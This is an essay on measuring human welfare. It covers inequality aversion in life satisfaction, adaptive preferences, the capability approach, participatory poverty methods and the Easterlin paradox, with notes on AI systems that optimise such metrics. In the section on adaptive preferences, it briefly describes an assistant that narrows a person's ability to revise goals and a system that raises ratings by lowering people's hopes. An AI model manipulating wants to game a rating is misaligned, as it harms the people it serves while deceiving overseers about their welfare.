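Average life satisfaction, like the WELLBY, counts a one-point gain equally, whoever receives it. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tested whether people agree. They recruited a sample of 300 people in the UK that reflected the population in age, sex and party loyalty.

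Participants read and rated descriptions of five lives. In the best, a person loves a well-paid job, sees a lot of family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. In the worst, the person is physically unable to work, visit anyone or exercise, and always feels lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Half the participants rated the lives before a series of gambles and half afterwards, and the order made no systematic difference.

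In one kind of gamble, participants imagined choosing a medical treatment for themselves. For example, a safe treatment would leave them at 8, while a risky one would raise them to 10 if it worked and lower them to 6 if it failed. In the other kind, they imagined being policymakers choosing between a policy that left everyone at 8 and one that took some people to 10 and others to 6. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The risk of the bad outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to 1 in a million if necessary, until the participant accepted the gamble.

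If one person in five ends up at 6 and the rest at 10, the average is 9.2, so a system that maximises average satisfaction would choose this policy over leaving everyone at 8. The median participant refused it, and accepted only when the share of losers fell to one in ten. The researchers estimated the point of indifference at a risk of about 14%. Someone who is indifferent at a risk p gives the loss (1 − p)/p times as much weight as the gain, so at 14% a fall of two points counts about six times as much as a rise of two. When participants were choosing for themselves, the median ratio was only about 2.2.

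When gambles involving death were excluded, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in life satisfaction, and 79% were averse to risk in their own lives. Neither tendency was related to their politics. These results are consistent with the evidence that people space the points on a satisfaction scale fairly evenly, because someone can regard the step from 2 to 4 as the same size as the step from 8 to 10 and still think it more important to help the person at 2.

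Cooper and colleagues then applied these preferences to official figures for the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. They calculated what level, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution:

| Gambles used | Taking account of strength of preference | Following the median participant |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments for oneself | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Policies for a population | 6.53 | 5.69 |

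All four figures are below 7.45, so by any of these methods the average overstates how well the country is doing. But the gap ranges from about half a point to 1.76 points. Nobody in the study judged the UK's distribution directly, and the calculation is sensitive to the few people with very low scores, for whom the official estimates are least certain.

The tiny probabilities are another source of error, because people tend to treat very small risks as larger than they are. A participant who refuses a risk of 1 in 10,000 may not have grasped how small it is. Cooper and colleagues repeated the calculation with a standard correction, under which people treat a chance of 1 in a million as about 1 in 500. The discounts shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74. With the most extreme correction they tried, the largest discount was 0.36. They had to extrapolate both corrections because they found no experiments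 that measured this distortion for risks below 1 in 100. The results still count against using a plain average, but the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

The study also shows how researchers can override the judgments they set out to collect. In the pilot, some participants rated a better-looking life below a worse one, explaining that they needed challenges, not a perfect life. Cooper and colleagues discarded these answers because they thought the participants had misunderstood what life satisfaction is meant to measure. They may be right, but Mill similarly disqualified judges who preferred the lower pleasure.

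About one participant in six could not complete all the gambles. Some said they lacked context, were uncomfortable with choices about death, or found it hard to decide on behalf of others. Those who did decide for others were usually more cautious than they were for themselves. Cooper and colleagues think that AI systems making decisions for large populations should also be cautious, and should not act on such calculations without human supervision. They also suggest that participants may have been cautious because they did not know what other people would want. If so, part of the discount reflects this ignorance rather than a dislike of inequality, and it might shrink if the people affected could discuss the choice.

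## The case against relying on what people say about their own lives

Ratings and comparisons both take people's own judgments as evidence of how well their lives are going. Critics object that hardship can change those judgments. A woman who has been hungry all her life may expect little, ask for little and tell a survey that she is content. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, the Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this objection from the 1980s onwards.

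### From sour grapes to a misleading metric

In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster begins with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants come from "a process that preempts the choice". If only preferences matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks they are sour because he can't have them, so his preference cannot justify keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive.

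LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious process, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He made no claim about what is objectively good for the fox. Sen and Nussbaum do make such claims about people. Applied to a welfare metric, their argument runs as follows:

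1. People who cannot get something often come to want it less.
2. People judge their lives partly by whether they have what they want, so those who want less report better lives.
3. Their lives have not improved. Someone who has stopped hoping for enough food is still underfed.
4. A metric checked only against such reports can therefore pass the check while understating deprivation, and a system that pursues it may leave deprived people as they are.

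Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, gives several reasons why deprived people lower their desires. They may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or convinced that the arrangement is legitimate. Taking pleasure in small mercies then makes sense because it protects them from constant disappointment. Sen also cites the common observation that a rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer for her whole family. If she answers for her family, a life-satisfaction survey would still record the answer as a rating of her own life.

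Sen needs evidence other than people's own reports to say that contented people are deprived, and he finds some in women's survival. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while poor countries had 97. With Africa's ratio of women to men, India would have had about 30 million more women. The contentment of the women who survived does not show that their families and governments treated women fairly.

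The conclusion also depends on how ratings respond to help. A system that maximises total satisfaction spends money where ratings will rise most, not where they are lowest. Suppose $100 of iron tablets would cure ten women of anaemia, but their ratings would rise only from 6.0 to 6.1 because they think of their tiredness as normal. If spending the same money on better office chairs would raise ten clerks' ratings from 6.0 to 6.3, the system would buy the chairs. If the women's ratings would instead rise by a full point once they felt the difference, it would buy the tablets, however content the women were before. Studies of disability, poverty and housing have measured how long such gains last.

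An AI system may also shape the wants it is supposed to satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an assistant that acts on a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to revise it, and argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not the same as flourishing. A system rewarded for high ratings might get them more easily by lowering people's hopes than by fulfilling them.

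### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

Sen's best-known evidence concerns illness, because doctors can check what people report. In the *British Medical Journal* in 2002, he compared two Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives in the country, with a life expectancy of about 74, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had short lives, poor schools and poor medical care, and the lowest rate of reported illness. The gap is old and has not closed:

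| Reported illness per 1,000 people | Kerala | Bihar | All India |
|---|---|---|---|
| New illnesses in rural areas, 1973–74 | 37 | 5 | 13 |
| All illness, 2017–18 | 294 | 25 | 79 |

The first row is derived from percentages in Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*. In the second row, the figures for Kerala and India come from *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, and the figure for Bihar comes from Mukherjee (2024), in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar*. The surveys defined illness differently, so figures should be compared only within a row. Bihar's record on survival has become more mixed. Mukherjee ranks it eighth among the major states for men's life expectancy but sixteenth for women's.

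Sen's explanation is that people with good schools and clinics learn to recognise treatable conditions that others accept as natural. He adds that Americans report even more illness than Keralites in disease-by-disease comparisons. If he is right, an AI system that placed new clinics wherever people reported the most illness would favour Kerala over Bihar.

But Keralites may really be ill more often, because they live longer and good care keeps people with chronic diseases alive. Srinivasan and colleagues tested part of this explanation with a 2014 survey of 333,104 people. Among people in the same broad age group with similar schooling and spending, the odds of reported illness in Bihar were still less than a third of those in Kerala, so an older population cannot explain most of the gap.

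Other evidence in the same survey seems to go against Sen. Across India, people with post-secondary education had 41% lower odds of reported illness than people with no formal education. If a lack of schooling hides illness, one might expect the reverse. However, the least educated may be so much sicker that they report more illness even while missing much of it. For example, if 30 in every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of them say so, while 10 in every 100 educated people are ill and all of them say so, the uneducated report 15 cases against 10 but still understate their illness by half.

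The length of reported illnesses also suggests that Biharis may have mentioned only their worse ones. In 1973–74, the temporary illnesses that people reported in rural Bihar lasted 17% longer than the national average, while those in rural Kerala were 17% shorter. By 2014 the pattern had disappeared, with Bihar 11% below the average and Kerala 5% above it.

Medical tests are better evidence than any of these comparisons. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. This supports Sen's claim that self-reports can hide ill health, but it is much weaker support for the claim that deprived people reduce their desires. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so people may fail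 to report it because they don't know they have it, rather than because they have lowered their hopes.

### The widows of Singur

Another of Sen's cases is a closer example of adapted standards. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. None of the widows described their health as "indifferent", the answer that depends most on what a person thinks she is entitled to expect. Widows in Bengal generally lived in worse conditions than widowers, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier.

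Men and women in Singur lived in the same place, so regional differences in schools and clinics cannot explain the gap. But women had less schooling and may have seen doctors less often, which might explain it. The widows may also have been younger. Whether they answered for themselves matters too, because in the 2014 survey the odds of reported illness were 68% higher when people spoke for themselves than when someone else in the household did. The percentages from Singur show that the two groups described their health very differently, but not how much of the difference came from resignation.

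Later surveys suggest that such differences can change. In rural India in 1973–74, women reportedly had fewer new illnesses than men, 11.6 per 1,000 compared with 13.5. In 2014, 99 women per 1,000 were reported ill, by themselves or a relative, compared with 80 men. Longer lives could explain part of this, but the change also fits Sen's view that education, paid work and politics change how women see their own interests.

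### Measuring what people can do and be

Sen and Nussbaum propose judging lives by what people are able to do and be, which is called the capability approach. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) illustrates the difference by comparing a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the fasting person could eat, so only the starving person lacks the capability to be well nourished.

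Sen's examples of capabilities include being able to avoid preventable disease, to read and write, and to appear in public without shame. He accepts that they have no common unit and that someone has to weigh them. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and thinks a decent society must secure a minimum level of each. Ruan and colleagues' decision rule sets similar minimums.

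Suppose an AI system can pay for one of two programmes for 1,000 village women:

| | Now | AI companion | Reading classes and a clinic bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Women who can read a prescription | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Women who can reach a clinic within an hour | 300 | 300 | 800 |

A system that maximised life satisfaction would choose the companion, and one that maximised these two capabilities would choose the classes and the bus. The small fall in satisfaction is invented but plausible. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme taught them about it, and then they became much more discontented. That programme could have counted as a failure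 on a life-satisfaction metric.

If only 500 women use the bus, the capability score remains 800, because the other 300 could go if they wished. But someone has to check that they could. A husband may forbid his wife to travel, and often the only way to learn this is to ask her. The capability approach therefore still uses self-reports, but it replaces questions about overall contentment with questions about particular opportunities, which leave less room for low expectations to affect the answers.

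Alex London and Hoda Heidari argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) that an AI system truly assists someone only if filling a gap in her capabilities also helps her pursue projects that add to her real freedom or well-being. A reading class would fail this test if it taught a woman nothing she could use.

### Informed contentment and hard bargains

The philosopher L. W. Sumner accepted that contentment can mislead, but still held that welfare depends on people's own view of their lives. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argued that a person's satisfaction with her life determines her welfare if it is informed and autonomous. Her satisfaction is informed if she would still be satisfied after learning the relevant facts about her life, and autonomous if it rests on her own values rather than on values produced by manipulation or an oppressive upbringing. Sumner would trust people's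 reports unless there is a reason to doubt them.

This condition deals well with the woman who thinks her anaemia is normal tiredness, because a researcher can explain that tablets would cure it and ask her again. It is harder to test whether her values are her own, since outside influences shape everyone's values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, raises a related difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). To build an AI system that follows the preferences people would have if they were informed and rational, designers must correct the preferences they observe, and they cannot work out how from the data alone.

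Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference separates the good ones from the bad. A painter who loses his sight and comes to love music may look back on the change and endorse it. This test seems right for the painter, but a woman raised to think that she should eat last may also endorse her preference to eat last, so the test can miss some of the cases that worried Sen.

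Serene Khader doubts that most such women have lost the desire for a better life. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she uses cases from development work to argue that apparently self-denying preferences are often bargains people make when their options are limited. A mother who gives her sons the best food may know that she is hungry but value their goodwill more than the meal, because she will depend on them in old age. Telling her about nutrition would not help, but a pension would let her eat without risking her future. Khader's cases show that such bargains happen, though not how common they are. A designer should therefore not conclude from a choice that the person places little value on what she gave up.

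Khader still thinks outsiders may question preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, provided they and the people concerned decide together what to do. Others think questioning such preferences at all is paternalistic. If a critic can dismiss any poor person's contentment as adapted, nothing people report can count as evidence against the critic's view. Mill's test risked the same flaw. The danger is greater with an AI system, because its designers could apply one theory of the good life to millions of people they have never met.

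The capability approach offers a partial answer by providing opportunities that people can decline. If a system funds a clinic bus for women who say they are content, none of them has to board it. But the money spent on the bus can't be spent on anything else, and if the women had asked for a mobile phone mast, the system has overruled them. Its designers need a better justification for that than the women's poverty.

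### Do comparisons escape the objection?

Low expectations distort ratings more than they distort comparisons. Suppose a person's rating of their life equals 5 plus its quality minus the quality they expect. A poor woman whose life has a quality of 3 and who expects 2 gives a rating of 6. An official whose life has a quality of 8 and who expects 9 gives a rating of 4, so the worse life gets the higher rating. If a clinic bus then raises the quality of the woman's life to 5 and her expectations to 4, her rating stays at 6 and doesn't reflect the improvement. But if she compares life with and without the bus, she judges both by the same expectations and prefers life with the bus.

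Elster's fox is a harder case. He says that the grapes are sour, not that he is happy without them. That is a judgment about the option itself, and he might repeat it if asked to choose between grapes and nothing. Similarly, a woman may refuse a place in a reading class because she thinks education is unfitting for someone like her. A comparison would record that belief as a preference against the class.

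Ignorance can also make people's preferences a poor guide, since nobody can prefer treatment for a disease she doesn't know she has. Telling people the facts would help, and so would a pilot like the one suggested for Mill's judges. A pilot may also change the mind of someone who refused an option because it seemed unfitting, but only if she can be persuaded to take part.

When a preference is really a bargain, a person's answer depends on who is listening. Suppose 30 of 100 women accept a savings account when it is offered in front of their husbands, and 70 of 100 similar women accept when asked alone. The difference suggests that many of the women who refused in front of their husbands were avoiding trouble at home. Even a woman's private answer reflects what would happen if her husband found out. It therefore shows which option she prefers in her present circumstances, and she might choose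 differently if she had her own income.

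## The case for letting communities choose the criteria

So far, researchers have decided what to ask about. Economists chose consumption and life satisfaction, philosophers drew up lists of capabilities, and the people affected answered the questions. Robert Chambers, a British scholar of rural development, wants poor people to choose the criteria too. Development workers call this the participatory approach.

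### Measuring what is easy to measure

Chambers (1995), in *Poverty and livelihoods*, describes a habit among economists of granting that poverty is more than a low income, analysing income or consumption because surveys record those, and soon writing as if the measured part were the whole. He puts it this way: "What is measurable and measured then becomes what is real". One of his examples is the Indian economist Montek Ahluwalia, who thought long life, health care and schooling equally relevant to poverty but studied consumption because the regular surveys covered it.

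He thinks the habit persists because a single scale suits officials in a capital, who have to compare districts and years. The scale also comes from industrial countries, where most poor people live in cities on wages or benefits. A village family may live partly on its own grain, fodder from common land and favours from a landlord, and much of that never appears as income.

The economist Martin Greeley argued that income should still come first while people are desperately poor, since food and basic goods are what they need most. Chambers replies with a report from a Pakistani village in 1994, where residents scored their sources of income against about 20 criteria of their own. "More income" was only the ninth or tenth criterion they listed, after having time at home and being able to share in neighbours' joys and sorrows. Outsiders expected well-paid work in Dubai to score highest, but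 it didn't, because it did badly on the social criteria. This is one colleague's account of one village, and people do not always name the most important thing first. Families who could consider a job in Dubai also may not have been as poor as the people Greeley had in mind.

### Jodha's two villages

Chambers has better evidence in N. S. Jodha's *Poverty Debate in India* (1988). Jodha, an Indian economist, had stayed in two villages in the dry west of Rajasthan for more than 20 days a month over three years, ending in 1965–66. When he returned to one of them in 1978, he saw a labourer come to collect her wages from his old landlord, who put her off by saying he had no change. She untied a knot in her sari and asked whether he needed change for 100 rupees or for 50. In the 1960s, nobody in the village could have changed a 100-rupee note.

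Jodha compared the incomes of 95 farm households in 1964–66 and 1982–84, leaving out 1963–64 because of a severe drought. Adjusted for prices, income per head had fallen by more than 5% in 38% of the households, risen by more than 5% in 47%, and changed little in the rest. The share of households below a poverty line of 180 rupees a year rose from 17% to 23%.

He then took the 35 households in his tables whose incomes had fallen and looked at the things villagers mentioned when they talked about getting on in life. Many of these concerned patrons, the richer villagers poor families relied on for work, loans and somewhere to live.

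| Share of the 35 households | 1963–66 | 1982–84 |
|---|---|---|
| With a member working as an attached or semi-attached labourer for a patron | 37% | 7% |
| Living on a patron's land or yard | 31% | 0% |
| Selling farm produce only through patrons | 86% | 23% |
| Where adults skip the third meal of the day in summer | 86% | 20% |
| Where women and children regularly wear shoes | 0% | 86% |
| With a member who travels outside the district by paid transport more than twice a year | 17% | 78% |
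| Regularly using milk or milk products | 34% | 6% |

A family that lived on a patron's land owed him unpaid labour, and one that borrowed seed from him paid exorbitant interest. Jodha argues that poor people give up such arrangements only when they can afford to. They could have other reasons, such as patrons no longer offering loans, but he counted only cases where the offer was still open.

Chambers reports that these households were better off on "37 out of their own 38 criteria", a figure other writers have often repeated. The count is right, since Jodha's tables list 38 indicators and he names milk as the only one that got worse. Even that decline may be a good sign, because families had found buyers for their milk and were selling nearly all of it.

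But 37 out of 38 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the indicators overlap. Three record whether a house is built wholly, partly or not at all of durable materials, so a family that adds one brick room to a mud house improves on two of them. Two more count cotton quilts and quilts made of old rags. The tables also give percentages only for the whole group, so they don't show how many of the 35 households improved on most of the indicators.

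Chambers also gives the villagers a larger part than they had. He says they named the 38 criteria. By Jodha's own account, he drew up the list himself from their anecdotes, then measured the items through interviews and observation, with his records from the 1960s supplying many of the earlier figures. The villagers' stories showed him what mattered to them, but he does not report asking them to rank the items, or how many of the 35 households thought their lives had improved. (Chambers puts the number of households at 36, which is what 38% of 95 comes to.)

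Jodha's main explanation for the disagreement between the two measures is that income in any one period goes up and down with the harvest, while better houses and freedom from a patron build up over many years. Surveys also miss small sources of income. When researchers followed up a questionnaire with long, repeated interviews in 78 households, they found 11% more income. Missed income would help explain a fall in measured income only if Jodha had missed more in the 1980s than in the 1960s.

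He also reports that average income in 1964–66 was 162 rupees a head, which is below the poverty line, but that only 17% of households were below it. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the poorest households were much larger than the others.

The tables leave out the households whose incomes rose, which limits what they can show about income as a metric. Several changes helped rich and poor alike. Piped drinking water, for example, cut the number of people with guinea worm, a parasite caught from pond water, from 58 to 4 across the 95 households. Income was a poor guide to who was doing well if everyone's life improved by about the same amount, but a better guide than the 35 households suggest if the households with rising incomes improved much more.

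Jodha thought the sample was too small to support general conclusions. He wanted researchers to use villagers' indicators alongside income figures, not in place of them.

### Sorting cards

Other methods let villagers do the measuring as well. The simplest is wealth ranking, for which Chambers cites a 1988 field manual by Barbara Grandin. The researcher writes the name of each household on a card and asks a villager who knows them all to sort the cards into piles, from richest to poorest. At least two other people then sort the cards separately. They may use different numbers of piles, so the researcher divides the number of each household's pile by the total number of piles and multiplies by 100. Suppose three villagers put a widow in the fourth of four piles, the fourth of five and the second of three. Her scores are 100, 80 and 67, which average 82, where 100 is the poorest possible.

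The researcher then asks what the households in each pile share, and the answers are the community's criteria. Facilitators at first asked only about wealth, but according to Chambers, villagers repeatedly insisted on a broader idea of a good or bad life. The criteria he collected from Asia and Africa include lacking land or livestock, being disabled or widowed, having to send children out to work, and being unable to bury one's dead decently. Some people were "poor in people", meaning they had nobody to turn to.

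In a participatory assessment in Armenia, people also consistently ranked single pensioners as the poorest in their communities, though the pensioners' incomes did not justify it. Ruggeri Laderchi's review of the field, *Participatory methods in the analysis of poverty* (2001), explains that the ranking reflected the pensioners' isolation. An aid system based only on income would have put other people first.

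### Krishna's ladder

Card sorting records how households stand today. In *Falling into Poverty*, the political scientist Anirudh Krishna (2003) wanted to know who had become poor over 25 years and who had escaped poverty. He first tried India's official consumption survey, which asks about more than 380 items, including 33 kinds of vegetable and the cost of air travel. Of the five village households he interviewed, two threw him out after two hours, when he was a quarter of the way through, and the other three gave up after 30 minutes. Two of the survey's own investigators told him in confidence how they managed, and one said they looked at how a household lived and used their "common sense".

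Krishna replaced the questionnaire with a method he calls Stages of Progress. Krishna (2009), in *Who Became Poor, Who Escaped Poverty, and Why?*, sets out seven steps:

1. Researchers bring together a group of men and women, old and young, of high and low status. Where women leave the talking to men, they hold a separate meeting for women.
2. They explain the study and make clear that nobody will gain anything by taking part.
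3. They ask what a household in this community typically does first as it climbs out of acute poverty, what it does next, and so on. The group then decides after which stage a household is no longer poor.
4. The group places every household on this ladder as it is today, as it was about ten years ago and as it was 25 years ago. A well-remembered event, such as India's state of emergency in 1975–77, fixes the earliest date.
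5. Each household goes into one of four categories: stayed poor, escaped poverty, became poor, or stayed out of poverty.
6. For a random 30% of the households in each category, the group explains what happened.
7. Researchers interview at least two members of each of these households separately at home.

In Rajasthan, groups in 36 villages all named the same first four stages: having enough food, sending children to school, owning clothes to wear outside the house, and paying off debts. All said a household was no longer poor once it had passed the fourth. In western Kenya, the poverty line came after the sixth stage, and a family with chickens, sheep and goats still counted as poor until it owned some cattle.

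Krishna asked about things that neighbours could check, such as whether the children had gone to school, and deliberately avoided asking whether a household was "better or worse" off than before. The researcher therefore infers a move up the ladder from two placements, not from the family's own comparison. Economists infer progress from two satisfaction ratings in much the same way, but here the community has decided which rung is higher.

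The researcher's question still influences the criteria. Krishna's teams asked what a household does as more money comes in, and people named things that money buys. That may be why his ladders consist of food, clothes and cattle, while Chambers's lists also include loneliness and demeaning work. Krishna's ladders would not show, for example, that a family was afraid of its landlord.

By 2009, Krishna and local partners had applied the method to 35,567 households in 398 communities in India, Kenya, Uganda, Peru and North Carolina. In every region, some households escaped poverty while others fell into it. *Why Growth Is Not Enough*, by Krishna, Kapila and colleagues, covers 36 villages in Gujarat, a state whose economy grew by more than 9% a year in the 1990s. Over 25 years, 9.5% of households in those villages escaped poverty and 6.3% became poor. The net change was about three percentage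 points, but nearly one household in six had moved into or out of poverty.

The reasons people gave for becoming poor are just as useful to someone designing a welfare metric. In the first 12 villages Krishna studied in Rajasthan, illness and medical costs were the main reason in 65 of 109 cases, and 97 cases involved loans from private lenders. Some families paid 8% interest a month, which doubles an unpaid debt in nine months. If a survey counts hospital bills as consumption, such a family will appear better off in the month that a medical bill pushes it into poverty.

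In 2004, Krishna tested the groups' memories in 61 villages where he had recorded people's assets in 1997. He asked groups there to recall where each household had stood seven years before. The households they placed on lower stages had owned less land, fewer animals and poorer houses. This is good evidence that neighbours can remember one another's possessions, but it does not test whether the ladder puts the right things in the right order.

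### Voices of the Poor

The World Bank took up participatory methods in the 1990s, partly in response to complaints that its poverty reports relied too heavily on consumption. *A rough guide to PPAs* (Norton, Bird and colleagues, 2001) traces the term "participatory poverty assessment" to Bank staff in 1992. By 1998, 43 of the Bank's 98 country poverty reports had included one. Some were research projects of up to eight months, while others took two or three weeks and added little more than human stories to an otherwise statistical text.

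The largest exercise, Voices of the Poor, provided background for the Bank's *World Development Report* of 2000/2001. According to the World Bank, it involved poor people in 23 countries and also drew on two reviews of earlier assessments. Ruggeri Laderchi summarises the five parts of well-being that one of its reports drew from people's answers:

- material well-being, including food all year round, housing and assets
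- physical well-being, meaning health, strength and appearance
- security, including safety from crime, war, corruption and natural disasters
- freedom of choice and action, including the power to avoid exploitation and rude or humiliating treatment
- good relations within the family and the community

A household consumption survey would cover most of the first heading and little of the other four. However, the researchers devised the five headings themselves. Another report from the same study organised the material under ten themes, and Ruggeri Laderchi doubts that any such framework simply emerges from what people say.

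Moore, Singh and Choudhary (1998), in *How Can We Know What They Want?*, were sceptical of such findings before the study appeared. They reviewed research on how poor people in Asia see poverty and concluded that the context, the researchers' values and the respondents' expectations had heavily filtered the findings. They accepted that poor people care about safety, status and dignity as well as consumption, but asked whether anyone had ever doubted it. Governments need to know how much people care about each, and they need answers that hold for large populations. Moore and colleagues did not expect more surveys to provide those answers.

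This criticism applies directly to welfare metrics, since the five headings, like the twelve domains of IEEE 7010, come without weights.

### Who speaks at the meeting

People may not speak freely in front of those they depend on. In 1963, nearly a third of the 35 households in Jodha's tables lived on a patron's land. They would probably not have told a public meeting, with the patron present, that they saw escaping him as progress.

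Krishna's teams in India waited for both upper-caste and lower-caste people to arrive before beginning, and the interviews at home gave people another chance to speak. He concedes that the interviews help only if people are not too afraid of the powerful to speak freely at home. In the first 12 villages, men's and women's groups also classified households separately and then settled their differences by debate. The groups may have agreed because the better-informed side convinced the other, or because the weaker side gave in. Publishing both groups' original classifications would at least show where they differed.

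Ruggeri Laderchi notes that poor people often describe others who are poorer still and regard them with "mixtures of pity, fear, disgust and hatred", and that these outcasts appear to be missing from the assessments. Separate groups and home visits cannot fix this if the community does not consider the outcasts members. A system that relied on the community's criteria could leave out the people who most need help.

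A community can also share a mistaken belief. Women's collectives in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, lost large sums on unproductive investments because local knowledge was wrong. Ruggeri Laderchi replies that people can misjudge an investment and still know what a good life is for them. That is a fair answer about investments, but it does not address Sen's concern that people become resigned to deprivation. If everyone in a village thinks it normal for women to eat last, no group is likely to name it as a sign of poverty.

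### When the answers decide who gets paid

Villagers who expect aid have a reason to describe themselves as poor, so Krishna repeatedly told every group that nobody would gain or lose by what they said. That precaution suits a study, but an AI system that pays cash according to the community's ranking could not truthfully make the same promise. Suppose villagers know that a grant will go to the ten poorest of 50 households. A family just above the cut-off gains by hiding a goat, and its friends gain nothing by reporting it. To reduce this problem, villagers could choose the criteria before they know which households will qualify, and someone else could check who meets them. Villagers could still favour criteria that fit their own families, but they would find it harder to promote individual households.

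### From one village to a country

Participatory studies usually choose their sites deliberately. Krishna looked for a mix of large and small communities, some near roads and some far from them. He had more money in Kenya, where his 71 communities represent the whole country, but he says the results from elsewhere are not statistically representative. A larger study is not necessarily more representative. The Asian Development Bank's *Learning from the Poor* (2007) covers more than 20,000 poor people in 842 places across seven Indian states, but estimating a national average would also require knowing how the researchers chose those places and people.

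Even with perfect samples, results from different places would be hard to combine. A family with food, schooling, decent clothes and no debts has left poverty by the standards of Rajasthan's villages, but in western Kenya it would still be poor if it had no cattle. An AI system that minimised the number of households their neighbours considered poor might help the Kenyan family and ignore an Indian family living the same way. Krishna accepts that his method cannot be used to compare poverty rates between countries. He designed it to find out why households in one place rise or fall, which may be enough for a system that works in a single district.

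Rankings also don't measure how much worse off one household is than another. The villagers in the card sort only put households in order, so the widow's average of 82 does not mean that she is twice as badly off as someone at 41. Ruggeri Laderchi calls it very arbitrary to read strength of preference into such rankings. She adds that economists are open to similar criticism, since they often assume they can compare one person's welfare with another's without saying how.

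Some practitioners reject the demand for comparable numbers. One reply to Moore and colleagues, summarised on the website Participatory Methods in *Comments on How Can We Know What They Want?* (1999), was that they had overlooked how much the goals of participatory work differ from those of other research. Participatory work is mainly meant to help people analyse their own situation and act on it. A village that decides to abolish ruinous funeral feasts after such a discussion has gained something, whether or not anyone can compare its ladder with another village's.

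Others combine the methods. In South Africa, Michael Carter and Julian May took categories of livelihood from a participatory assessment and used them to classify households in a large survey. A designer could do the same with criteria, asking communities how they recognize a poor household and then measuring those signs in a random sample. To turn the criteria into one metric, the designer would also have to ask people to choose between them, for example between owning a cow and being out of debt to a moneylender.

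## Do satisfaction scores keep their meaning as countries grow richer?

Krishna's village groups used the same ladder of stages for every date, so a family with enough food and its children in school was at the same stage in 1977 as in 2002. Life-satisfaction scales don't have fixed steps like these, so a 7 given in 1960 may not mean the same as a 7 given today. This matters for any system that follows a population for decades, because in several rich countries incomes have multiplied while average ratings have barely moved.

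### The Easterlin paradox and its critics

The American economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones did, but that the national average had risen and then fallen, with "little indication of any net trend up or down". The modern version, in Easterlin and O'Connor's *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022), is that happiness rises with income at any one time, both among the people of a country and among countries. But over the long run, countries' growth in income and happiness are not significantly related. "Happiness" here usually means a life-satisfaction rating.

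Happiness can rise over time without contradicting the paradox. O'Connor (2026), in a later review also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, points out that most of the countries studied did become happier over long periods. Suppose average satisfaction rises by 0.3 points over 20 years in two countries, one growing by 1% a year and the other by 5%. Both populations are more satisfied, but the faster growth has brought no extra satisfaction.

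Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, disputed the paradox with data on many more countries. They found higher average ratings in richer countries, no income above which the link disappeared, and rising happiness in countries that grew. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, found that satisfaction rose about equally steeply with income in comparisons between people, between countries and over time. If people cared mainly about their income relative to their compatriots', satisfaction would rise much less when everyone's income grew than it does between poor and rich people in the same year. In all three comparisons, satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, so going from $500 a year to $600 added as much as going from $50,000 to $60,000. The estimates over time were the least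 precise.

Easterlin and O'Connor reply that their critics mistake short-term fluctuations for long-term trends. Satisfaction usually falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so if a country's surveys begin at the bottom of a slump, income and satisfaction will rise together even if satisfaction only returns to its earlier level. This happened in much of eastern Europe, where the surveys began after the collapse of communism. The 2022 study therefore analysed 13 such countries separately. This could look like a way to exclude inconvenient data, but even among those 13, faster growth did not speed up the recovery in satisfaction.

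By the largest estimate in Easterlin and O'Connor's 2022 study, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a century of that extra growth would leave a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) reports that in Gallup's worldwide surveys, a country that much richer than another has an average rating only about 0.6 points higher. The estimated effect over time is therefore no smaller than the gap between rich and poor countries that gives rise to the paradox. Easterlin and O'Connor's case depends instead on their finding that the link between growth and happiness is too unreliable across countries to be statistically significant.

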